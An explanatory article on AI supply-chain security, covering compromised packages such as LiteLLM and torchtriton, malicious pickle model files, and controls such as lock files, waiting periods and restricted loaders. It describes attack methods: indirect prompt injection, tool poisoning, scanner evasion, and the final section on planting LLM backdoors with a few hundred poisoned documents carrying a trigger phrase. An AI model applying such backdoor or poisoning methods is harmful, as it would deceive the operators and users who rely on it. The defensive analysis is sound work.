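# Supply-Chain Security for AI Systems: Compromised Components and When the Law Treats Them as Sabotage

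## What an AI system is built from and what counts as a supply-chain attack

Supply-chain security for AI systems is the practice of keeping compromised components out, establishing where each component came from, and responding when a compromised one gets through. A component is anything in an AI system that someone else can supply: software, a trained model, a dataset, a tool, an online service or a chip. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component, or with the way its supplier builds or delivers it, before the target uses it. The target then installs the compromised component itself, usually from a source it has good reason to trust. Depending on the facts, the law may treat the attack as a product safety issue, a crime, grounds for barring a supplier from government contracts, or the act of a foreign state.

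### From training data to running service

A company wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their orders. Very few organisations train a large model from scratch, so the company downloads one and adapts it. The chatbot's supply chain therefore starts with people the company will never deal with.

The model's developer gathers training text from web crawls, public datasets and data vendors, and pays annotators to label or rank examples. A public dataset may be only a list of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the original content with malicious content. This is one form of data poisoning, the placing of material in training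 data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning a relatively small share of the dataset may be enough.

Datasets can also be compromised without an attacker. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites the Stanford Internet Observatory's identification, in December 2023, of 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a five-billion-item collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many other generators were derived from the same collection, and nobody could list them all.

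Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the developer distributes these as files. Nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its weights, as a programmer can with a script. This makes weights a good place to hide a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted after users had trained the model further for their own purposes, and after additional safety training.

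The company gets its weights from a model hub, a website that hosts model files for download. Hugging Face is the main one. The uploader may not be the original developer, because other people merge models, train them further, or quantise them (store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware), and they often share the result under much the same name as the original. Vassilev and colleagues point to recent work in which a model looks benign at full precision but becomes harmful once quantised. The file itself can also be dangerous, because some formats let a saved model carry code that runs when a program loads it. In February 2024, researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code of this kind, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.

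The company now trains the model a little further on its own support transcripts and writes software around it. Most of that software comes in packages, which are bundles of reusable code with a name and a version number. Installation tools fetch these packages, and the other packages they usually depend on, from a package registry, a public server such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that together cover the route from data collection to serving. The projects have 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The company's chatbot would need only some of the 48 projects, so it would depend on less code, though probably still far more than the staff could read.

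A build pipeline is the automated system that turns a maintainer's source code into the package that the company installs, and then publishes that package. Pipelines hold the credentials for publishing, so whoever controls one can ship code under the maintainer's name. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the pipeline of LiteLLM, a package that gives applications one interface to many model providers, to publish a malicious release. The release stole cloud credentials and the keys to its users' servers.

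The company can run two basic checks when a file arrives. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes, so a match with the publisher's hash shows that the file arrived intact. A signature is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity approved a file with a given hash. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance on AI supply chains, warns that these methods verify data only against its source and miss any modification made before publication. A compromised pipeline can even produce valid signatures for its malicious output. With ordinary software, an independent party can sometimes rebuild the package from source and compare hashes. This does not work for weights, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a hash authenticates a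 file but does not show how it was made.

To turn the model into a service, the company packages the model and its software into a container image, a ready-to-run bundle that typically starts from a base image another firm maintains. The company writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. It also gives the model a store of documents to consult and tools to use, perhaps to look up orders and issue refunds. The service runs on graphics processors, with their drivers and firmware, probably in a cloud provider's data centre.

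The company could instead have rented a model over the internet and skipped several of these steps. It would have had fewer components to check, but less ability to check them. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of GPT-4, whose score on a much-cited test of recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. Customers could not return to an older version or consult a public changelog.

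### Three definitions

*Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020) is a catalogue of attack techniques that the US non-profit MITRE keeps up to date. It lists *AI Supply Chain Compromise* (technique AML.T0010) under initial access, the stage at which an attacker first gets into a system. MITRE writes that adversaries may gain this access "by compromising the unique portions of the AI supply chain". Sub-entries cover hardware, AI software, data, models, container registries and the tools that AI agents use. MITRE adds that an attacker will sometimes need a second means of access before a compromised component is useful.

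The word "unique" limits the entry, but not precisely. The entry covers a malicious release of LiteLLM, since LiteLLM is AI software. It is hard to say whether it also covers a malicious release of a general-purpose library that draws the chatbot's web page, though that release might expose the same customers. MITRE has a separate entry, *Malicious Package*, for packages that may look useful for an AI task and do harm on import. ATLAS's definition requires an adversary, so it excludes accidents, but it doesn't matter whether the adversary's motive is theft, espionage or vandalism.

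Vassilev and colleagues give supply-chain attacks their own class, NISTAML.05, but no glossary entry. They note that AI is software and inherits the weaknesses of software supply chains, and that AI development adds dependencies on data collection and scoring, third-party models, and plugins. However, they cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, which leaves two kinds of supply-chain attack, data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning includes offering "maliciously designed models" to developers who build on other people's work. Their index lists only model poisoning under supply-chain attacks and puts data poisoning under attacks on availability and integrity. The theft of credentials through LiteLLM would thus fall under conventional software security, which they call critical but do not cover. They also expressly exclude flaws that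 cause failures without an adversary.

In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, released joint guidance on the AI supply chain with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is for organisations that build or buy AI systems. It sorts the supply chain into six groups of components (training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services) and describes what can go wrong in each, but it does not define an attack. It also advises buyers to demand an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a system contains.

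This guidance has the widest scope of the three documents and does not require intent. Under it, a cloud provider with careless security habits is a supply-chain risk, and so is low-quality or biased data. The guidance links each risk to a NIST class where possible, and for bad data it lists "None (not an intentional attack)". It also discusses evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to fool a finished model without tampering with any component. This breadth makes the guidance more useful for drawing up a list of suppliers to question than for deciding whether something was a supply-chain attack. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, describes a taxonomy from Oxford University and the firm Plexal that extends the term further, to data flows and the environments in which systems run.

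The differences are easier to see against the parts of the chatbot.

| Part of the chatbot | Usual supplier | Australian Cyber Security Centre | MITRE, AML.T0010 | Vassilev and colleagues, supply-chain section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Websites, dataset publishers, labelling firms | Data | Data | Data poisoning |
| Downloaded weights | Model developer, or someone who uploads a variant | Model | Model | Model poisoning |
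| Packages | Companies and volunteer maintainers | Software | AI software | Mentioned, not treated |
| Container image | Hardware and cloud firms, open-source projects | No separate mention | Container registry | No mention |
| Tools | Software firms, individual developers | No separate mention | AI agent tool | Plugins mentioned, not treated |
| Processors and drivers | Chip makers | Hardware | Hardware | No mention |
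| Rented model or cloud service | AI and cloud providers | Third-party services | No entry of its own | No separate mention |

The chatbot's document store is hard to classify under all three schemes. Suppose an attacker edits a web page that the chatbot will read while answering a customer, adding text that the model treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and classify it separately from supply-chain attacks, because the attacker controls something the model reads at run time and has not changed the training data or the model. The Australian guidance mentions the same technique under data poisoning. ATLAS counts it as a supply-chain attack when the instruction is inside a tool. According to MITRE's *AI Agent Tool*, poisoned tools can contain malicious code or prompt injections and can change how the agent calls its other tools. The working definition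 at the start of this section requires the tampering to happen before use, so it covers a poisoned tool but not a web page that the attacker edits while the service is running.

### Accident, outside tampering and the maker's design

None of these documents sorts cases by who was at fault, but responsibility depends heavily on whether a component contains a mistake, an outsider altered it, or its maker designed it to do something the user does not want.

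A case study in the Australian guidance covers both a mistake and an attack. Programmers had left critical vulnerabilities in the way several major AI frameworks and libraries load saved data, which an attacker could exploit to steal access tokens or run code on the victim's machine. In 2024, somebody put hostile code into a published AI library before it reached its users, who then installed cryptocurrency-mining malware without knowing it. Security guidance tends to group such cases together, probably because the operator's first steps may be much the same in both (find the affected version and replace it).

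When an outsider alters a component, the supplier is also a victim. MITRE's *Container Registry* describes an attacker who overwrites an existing name or tag with a manipulated image, so that users and automated pipelines that rely on it pull the attacker's version. According to MITRE's *Data*, an attacker can poison a private dataset by changing the labels that an outside labelling service produces. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes an attacker who rewrites the parameters or descriptions of harmless tools already in place to keep a lasting influence over the agent. If the attacker does this inside the agent operator's own environment, it is a later step in an existing attack, and the supplier may not have been involved.

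Hash and signature checks don't catch a malicious component that comes from its own maker, because the maker really did release the file. MITRE's ATLAS covers this case in several places. The poisoned model in *Publish Poisoned Models* may be an altered copy of an existing model or an entirely new one, and *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers adversaries who create the malicious tool themselves. A maker can also publish a harmless component, wait for people to adopt it, and then send out a malicious update. *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* explains that this works because buyers tend to look hardest at a component when they first consider it. "Tampering" is a strained word for what a maker does to its own product, but both ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy count malicious design as a supply-chain attack, and it would be odd to leave it out.

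Real cases will not always fit these categories. An employee who secretly adds a backdoor to a model has an insider's access but acts against the company's wishes, as an outside attacker would. A provider that makes its hosted model refuse more requests does so deliberately, and many customers dislike it, but few people would call the change an attack. The fall in GPT-4's score on prime numbers is harder to classify, because a benchmark can show that a model's behaviour changed without showing why.

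Attacks are even harder to distinguish from mistakes and design choices when the problem lies in a model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they often can open-source code. They also cite a theoretical method for creating undetectable backdoors, though it has yet to prove practical. If the company's chatbot gives dangerously wrong answers on one topic, the cause might be poor data, poisoned data or the developer's own choice, and the weights may look the same in each case. An investigator would have to examine training records, access logs and messages between the people involved.

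### The facts on which the legal answers turn

How a court, a regulator or a procurement officer classifies such an event depends mainly on what someone altered, who altered it and why, and what the operator used the system for.

What was altered matters partly because of who owned it. The attackers who published a malicious release of LiteLLM used someone else's pipeline to do it. Someone who buys a lapsed domain and fills it with poisoned text has changed only a website they now own, and a developer who trains a backdoor into its own model has changed its own product. All three can do comparable damage to the company with the chatbot, but a law against breaking into other people's computers fits the first far more easily than the other two.

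Sabotage differs from a programmer's mistake because it is deliberate, but laws vary in how much intent they require. A duty to sell secure products can apply to a manufacturer who meant no harm. Sabotage offences generally require more than carelessness, though the required mental state varies by statute. The meaning of "supply-chain risk" also varies among the US statutes that let the government exclude a supplier.

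How a system is used can change the answer even when the component and the culprit stay the same. A malicious package that exposes customer records in a shop's chatbot raises questions about national defence when it is in a system that schedules military transport. Yet someone who uploads a poisoned package to a public registry often does not know who will install it, and so may not have had its most serious consequence in mind.

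## Checking software packages before they are installed

A malicious package can do harm as soon as somebody installs it, so useful checks either come before installation or limit what the installed code can reach. Public reports on recent attacks include how long the packages were online and sometimes how often they were downloaded, which is enough to tell fairly precisely which checks would have helped.

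### Why installing a package is enough to run its code

The installer or the programming language may run part of a software package without the user asking, whereas a downloaded document does nothing until someone opens it. On npm, the JavaScript registry, a package can include a script that runs automatically on every machine that installs it (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). Developers use these scripts for routine tasks such as compiling code for the local processor.

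Attackers can also use a less visible method, which is to include a startup file in a Python package. Once the package is installed in an environment, Python runs that file every time it starts there, even if the application never uses the package.

Other malicious code runs only when a program loads the package, which is usually soon after installation because people install packages to use them. Microsoft (2026) described an attack of this kind in July, in which someone republished five versions of the AsyncAPI packages on npm within about ninety minutes.

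However the code starts, it runs with the permissions of the person or machine that installed it. On a developer's laptop or in a build pipeline, those permissions usually let it read credentials such as the passwords, keys and access tokens for cloud accounts, code repositories and package registries.

### How a bad version reaches a registry

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, some with names that imitate those of popular packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Users create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, which makes review difficult. OSV's *MAL-2026-2725* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records malicious code in an npm package called agent-framework-web. The name resembles that of Microsoft's agent-framework, though the entry does not claim that the resemblance was deliberate.

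An attacker can also publish a malicious package under the same name as a real one in a different repository. In December 2022, the nightly test builds of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, depended on a package called torchtriton that the project kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip, Python's standard installer, installed the PyPI copy instead. This affected people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December. Once a program loaded the malicious package, it collected system details and files from the user's home directory, including keys for logging in to other machines. PyTorch's stable releases did not use torchtriton. The maintainers renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI themselves.

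An attacker who steals a publishing credential can release a new version of the real package. LiteLLM lost its PyPI token through a compromised dependency, the security scanner Trivy. On 24 March 2026, attackers used the token to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*, the malware stole cloud credentials, server keys and database passwords, and spread through clusters of servers. The attack was discovered when the package crashed inside a code editor. LiteLLM's public repository had no release matching either version.

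PyPI says the malicious packages were quarantined 2 hours 32 minutes after upload, whereas LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would have produced only 68,000 downloads, even if every user had taken the newest version. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

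On 8 October 2026, a similar attack hit Tensorlake, whose service runs AI agents and AI-generated code in isolated environments. Researchers found malware in version 0.5.144 of the npm package that developers install to use the service. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the package had about 12,000 downloads a week and that the malware was detected in about 11 minutes, but does not state when it was removed. The malware ran during installation on the developer's machine, where Tensorlake's isolation did not apply. It searched for npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI development tools.

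The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) identified the malware as a worm that can use its victims' publishing rights to republish infected packages, so one infected developer can expose everyone who uses that developer's work. How the attacker got into Tensorlake is less certain, but Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) connects the incident with ChainDrop, a campaign that had earlier relied on stolen publishing credentials. Compromises can also spread from general-purpose software to AI companies, as one did from TanStack, a set of web-development packages, to Mistral AI.

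On 21 October 2026, seven months after the first attack on LiteLLM, an attacker took over the project's build pipeline. LiteLLM wrote that the pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and container images with the same malware stayed available for almost another hour.

LiteLLM first suspected a recently patched flaw but later traced the attack to a leaked master key, according to the summary in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. In May, a configuration file containing the key had gone into a public repository. The team spotted the mistake, but nobody revoked the key. In October the attacker used it to obtain the access token of the organisation's owner, and then the tokens of two engineers. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its rules so that any two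 engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to trigger the release and another to approve it.

An attacker can abuse a build pipeline without stealing a credential. npm's Trusted Publishing feature lets a maintainer name the GitHub repository that may publish a package, but npm used to check only the repository's name. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish the package. Researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. GitHub, which owns npm, has since released fixes, and Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

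On 17 November 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package, a toolkit for building AI agents, to the genuine project on PyPI. Microsoft has not disclosed how the attacker got in. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined the first, version 1.26.1, after 31 minutes. Version 1.26.2 appeared two minutes after that quarantine, so the attacker could still publish, and it lasted about 8 minutes. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, says the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the repository, so a customer who inspected the source on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

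The package has 192,534 downloads a month, according to OX Security figures reported in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*. The malware searched for credentials to Azure, AWS, GitHub, Docker and Hugging Face, and tried to obtain new ones from cloud services. The framework still worked as usual, so users had little reason to suspect anything. *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Kurmi, 2026) describes an earlier attack on another of Microsoft's Python packages, with three malicious versions published on 19 May.

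### Mostly theft

All four projects serve AI developers, but the attackers seem to have been after credentials. None of the reports describes an attempt to change how a model behaves.

AI software is a good place for attackers to look for credentials. A server that runs LiteLLM, for instance, may hold a key for every model provider it connects to. About four and a half hours after the October malware sent its data out, the security firm Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen AWS keys to see which could access AI models. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* describes a grey market where resellers offer stolen AI access at a steep discount. Some companies had lost millions of dollars in charges before they noticed.

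A few attacks did more than steal credentials. In September 2026, malware in a plugin for MemOS, a memory system for AI agents, also exposed users' prompts, according to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*. The Tensorlake malware could wipe a victim's home directory if the victim revoked certain stolen tokens while the malware was running. This destructive feature was probably meant to protect the theft. Stolen credentials could also be used to attack a model later. For example, someone with a developer's Hugging Face token might be able to replace that developer's model files, but there is no report of this in the four cases.

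### What each control would have stopped

The first control is to pin package versions by hash. A lock file lists the exact version of every package an application uses, with a hash for each file, and the installer rejects any file that does not match its hash. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers alone, such as the output of pip's "freeze" command, is not a lock file.

In all four cases, pins made before the attack would have protected users. In March, users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies, according to LiteLLM's statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. In October, the images themselves were malicious, including those behind standing labels such as "latest", so users would also have needed to pin the image by its hash.

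Lock files would have protected agent-framework's users unless they updated those files while the bad versions were online. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* claims that lock files would not have helped, because the releases came from the genuine publisher. But Taylor lists two groups at risk, people who installed without a pin or lock file and people who merged an automated update. Pins protect least when they are changed often. PyTorch produces a new nightly build every day, and anyone who locked one during the last week of December 2022 could have locked in the malicious torchtriton.

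The second control is a waiting period, which protects a project when it updates a pinned version. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, such as three days, by which time someone has usually found any malware. Three days would have been enough for both LiteLLM attacks and for agent-framework, and almost certainly for Tensorlake, but torchtriton was online for longer than that.

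An internal mirror is a package registry that a company runs for itself. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which makes development environments, told Help Net Security that teams should install only approved versions from such a mirror. This would have stopped the torchtriton attack if pip had no access to other sources, because pip would have installed the mirror's package of that name. It would also have stopped the other three attacks if approval had taken longer than detection. Teams can apply the same rule to coding agents that choose their own packages.

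A mirror that copies every new release automatically gives none of this protection, and may keep serving a malicious version after PyPI has removed the original. Taylor advises users to search their mirrors and caches for leftover copies. Approval takes staff time, and for a system with thousands of dependencies, in practice it may consist of a waiting period with some automated scanning.

Blocking install scripts helps in fewer cases. npm has a setting that blocks them, and pip can refuse source packages, whose setup code runs during installation. The npm setting would have stopped the Tensorlake malware from starting as it did. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the malware in agent-framework or the October release of LiteLLM, which both used Python startup files, or in torchtriton, which ran when a program loaded it. PyPI says that the March LiteLLM malware ran on install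 but does not describe the mechanism, so it is unclear whether blocking scripts would have stopped it. Some legitimate packages need their install scripts, so a team that blocks scripts will have to keep a list of exceptions.

The remaining two controls are meant to limit the damage when malicious code does run. Paulsen recommends that teams delete each build environment after its job and use credentials that expire within an hour. After the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker waited more than four hours before testing AWS keys stolen from build machines, and one-hour keys would have been useless by then. A disposable environment would not have contained the personal files that torchtriton collected. In March, such an environment would have limited the theft from builds, but not from servers running LiteLLM.

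Short-lived environments are less effective against malware that acts immediately. A worm like Tensorlake's needs only a few minutes with a publishing token. The agent-framework malware tried to request new cloud tokens from inside the build, which works only if the build has permission to request them. StepSecurity, one of the firms that analysed it, found no confirmation that any cloud service had issued such a token. A team therefore has to limit what the build can request as well as how long it lasts.

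Lastly, a company can block outbound connections to any address not on an approved list. Malicious code would still run, but it could not send out the data it collected. The agent-framework malware sent its data to a public service for testing web requests, which few build machines need to contact. LiteLLM's attackers also sent data to outside servers, in March and October. An approved list would probably have stopped all three transfers.

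Torchtriton is a harder case because it sent data out through domain-name lookups, which many firewalls allow. Tensorlake's malware could get a new server address from a public blockchain, so a list of known bad addresses would soon have been out of date. A list of approved addresses would have worked better, but a build machine that publishes packages must be able to reach npm, and the worm could have spread over the same connection.

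### An exposure estimate for agent-framework

A rough estimate of how many people received a malicious version needs three numbers:

downloads of the bad version = downloads per minute × minutes online × share of users who take the newest version

TechRadar reports about 6,900 downloads a day for agent-framework, or 4.8 a minute. At that rate, version 1.26.1 would have had 149 downloads in the 31 minutes it was online, and version 1.26.2 would have had 38 in its 8 minutes, for a total of 187. TechRadar's estimate of around 150 seems to count only version 1.26.1.

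These figures assume that everyone took the newest version. For LiteLLM in March, PyPI compared actual downloads with normal traffic and concluded that 40 to 50% of installs did not pin a version. The same calculation for October gives roughly 21%, based on Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads in the 101 minutes before quarantine and Socket's figure of about 23 million downloads in a normal week. If agent-framework's users resemble LiteLLM's, the two malicious versions had between about 40 and 90 downloads.

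The true number could be well outside this range. IT-Administrator points out that the public counts cover the whole project and do not show how often anyone installed the two bad versions. Traffic also varies with the time of day. Some downloads come from security scanners and put nobody at risk, while a single download by a company's mirror could reach hundreds of machines.

A team's risk depends on how often it installs packages. The malware was available for 39 of the 1,440 minutes on 17 November, so a build machine that fetched the newest version once that day, at a random time, had about a 3% chance of getting it. A machine that fetched the newest version every half hour was certain to get it.

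With a waiting period, the formula counts only the minutes a package was online after the wait ended. The table omits Tensorlake because its removal time is unknown.

| Malicious release | Time online | Exposure left with a 1-hour wait | 1-day wait | 3-day wait | 7-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Nearly 5 days | About 4 days | About 2 days | None |
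| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 152 minutes | 92 minutes | None | None | None |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 104 minutes | 44 minutes | None | None | None |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | None | None | None | None |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | About 8 minutes | None | None | None | None |

The estimate of 40 to 90 downloads would fall to zero if every agent-framework user had waited even an hour, and by half if only half of them had.

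A waiting period depends more on scanning by security firms and researchers than on other users installing the malware first and discovering it. Security firms caught the agent-framework malware, and researchers found Tensorlake's within minutes, though the March attack on LiteLLM surfaced when a user's software crashed. Waiting gives little protection against malware that scanners miss and that has no noticeable effects until the wait is over.

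Waiting before installing new releases also delays security fixes. Suppose the packages in an application receive ten security fixes a year, on separate dates. A three-day wait leaves the application running with a known flaw for up to 30 extra days a year, and a seven-day wait for up to 70. During that time attackers can read the fix and work out what it repairs.

This matters a good deal for AI software, which is now receiving many fixes. By June 2026, more than a third of the security advisories for PyPI packages concerned AI tools, according to *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* by Safety, a company that sells package security. Common faults in AI frameworks included missing authentication and broken access control. An operator would not want to leave such flaws open for a week on an internet-facing service.

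PyPI's answer is to pair the waiting period with vulnerability scanning. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used update tools, skip the wait for security updates by default. This avoids most of the harm from waiting, provided that somebody has published an advisory and the tool recognises it. Safety found that 12% of advisories never receive a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and that these are concentrated in AI software. A tool that relies on CVEs would delay those fixes like any other update.

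In the 2026 cases with known removal times, waiting one day to install a new release would have prevented as many infections as waiting seven, and would have delayed fixes by one day instead of seven. The torchtriton case supports a longer wait, although people who install nightly builds generally want that day's version. Three days is a sensible default for most packages, and a team can override it manually when a serious fix comes out.

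## Checking models and datasets made by others

A company can pin a downloaded model by its hash and wait a few days before using it, as it would with a software package. Pinning works equally well for both, but waiting helps less with a model because the scanners that find credential-stealing code in packages do not examine what a model has learned.

An attacker can hide something in three places in a downloaded model. The file that holds the weights can include code that runs when a program loads it. The weights themselves can have a backdoor, even if the file contains no code. Or the attacker can leave the weights alone and change what comes with them, such as the template that turns a customer's question into a prompt, or the wrapper script that passes the prompt to the model and formats the answer.

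Hidden code, backdoors, and templates and wrappers each need a separate check, because a model can pass any two of these checks and still fail the third. Hidden code acts on the machine, so an inspector can look for it in the file or watch what the machine does. A backdoor affects only the model's output, so an inspector has to study the model's behaviour or its internal calculations to find it. Templates and wrappers are ordinary text that a programmer can read, although few people do.

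### Files that run code when loaded

Most malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is in effect a small program that Python runs when somebody loads the file. Many instructions only create numbers and lists, but others import a function from any library on the machine and call it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a file that calls the function for sending commands to the operating system. Legitimate models use the same instructions to rebuild complicated objects, so a loader cannot just ignore them.

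Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file stores only the values of the weights and cannot call a function. The user still needs code that defines the model's structure and prepares its inputs. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that sharing weights alone shifts the trust to this other code. Safetensors also doesn't prevent backdoors, because a backdoor can be contained in the values of the weights.

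Pickle remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 21% offered nothing else. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, so a company should check which one its software loads.

People who have to use pickle have two main defences: scanners, which look for known dangerous functions and warn the user, and restricted loaders, which only call functions on an approved list. PyTorch has had a restricted loader, the weights-only loader, since 2022 and has used it by default since November 2024. PickleBall, another restricted loader, creates a separate list for each machine-learning library by analysing the library's source code.

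Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. Digregorio and colleagues later repeated the comparison on nearly the same models, adding two tools, Fickling and their own RE-MOAT. They relabelled 21 of the malicious models as harmless, which affects the results in the last two columns.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed, Kellas and colleagues | Harmless models flagged or blocked, Kellas and colleagues | Malicious models missed, Digregorio and colleagues | Harmless models flagged or blocked, Digregorio and colleagues |
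|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scans the file | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.5% | 12.7% |
| ModelTracer | Watches loading for a few known signs of attack | 47.6% | 0% | 28.8% | 0.4% |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | One fixed approved list | 0% | 37.7% | 0% | 42.5% |
| PickleBall | An approved list for each library | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 26.5% |
| Fickling | Approved list of trusted libraries | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 42.5% |
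| RE-MOAT | Watches loading for anything unusual | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0% |

ModelTracer missed so many because it looks for only a few actions, such as opening a network connection, and ignores malicious file reads and writes. The restricted loaders missed none, but they also blocked many harmless models, which can lead people to switch the loaders off. The maintainers of flair, a language-processing library, disabled PyTorch's restricted loader in their code because flair models would not load with it.

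RE-MOAT loads the model in a container and records every request it makes to the operating system. It compares these requests with a short list of what the framework normally does at that stage. Contacting a remote server while loading from a local disk, for example, would not be on the list. The method does not depend on recognising a particular trick, and it caught all 27 test attacks that its developers built from known and newly found weaknesses in two frameworks.

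RE-MOAT's perfect score in the comparison depends on the relabelling; with the original labels, it missed 26.2%. Eighteen of the 21 relabelled models did little more than print a message, which Digregorio and colleagues argue does not harm the machine. The original labels are probably the better guide for a company deciding whether to accept a model, because there is seldom a good reason for a model file to run an unexpected command, even a harmless one.

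Digregorio and colleagues also ran RE-MOAT on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Nobody inspected the rest by hand, so the number it missed is unknown. The test covered only loading, so it could not have caught code that runs only when the model answers its first question. RE-MOAT also has no defence against malware that detects monitoring and stays inactive, though its developers know of no model in circulation that does this.

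Those 23 files are about one in 3,400, so at that rate 100,000 files would include about 29 malicious ones. With the error rates that Kellas and colleagues measured, ModelScan would catch 26 of them and flag about 6,300 harmless files, or roughly 240 false alarms for each malicious file caught. The true ratio could be quite different, because the harmless models in that test came from only 16 libraries. But staff who see this many false alarms will probably start to ignore the alarms.

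These tests used known attacks, and scanners do much worse against new ones. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found 133 functions in common Python libraries that an attacker could misuse from a pickle file, and the best scanner tested missed 89% of them. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that one of its attacks evaded scanners 63% of the time.

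Pradhan and colleagues also claim to be the first to get past PyTorch's weights-only loader. Kellas and colleagues had left open whether anyone could build an attack from approved functions alone. If the claim holds up, the zeros in the table show only that restricted loaders stop older attacks. Restricted loaders are still much better than a scanner alone, but a company should get the same model in safetensors if it can.

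Even a format with a good reputation can be unsafe if the software that reads it has a flaw. Keras, another machine-learning framework, has a file format with a safe mode that is supposed to block hidden code. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let a Keras file run code even with safe mode on. Hugging Face added one security firm's detection rules for the flaw, but other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later.

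### Backdoors from poisoned data

An attacker without access to a developer's files may still be able to plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned text needed as a percentage of that data. At 0.1%, for instance, poisoning a large model would take an unrealistic amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Half of them trained on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter. The other half, which included only the two smallest model sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned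 documents into the data. They trained each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

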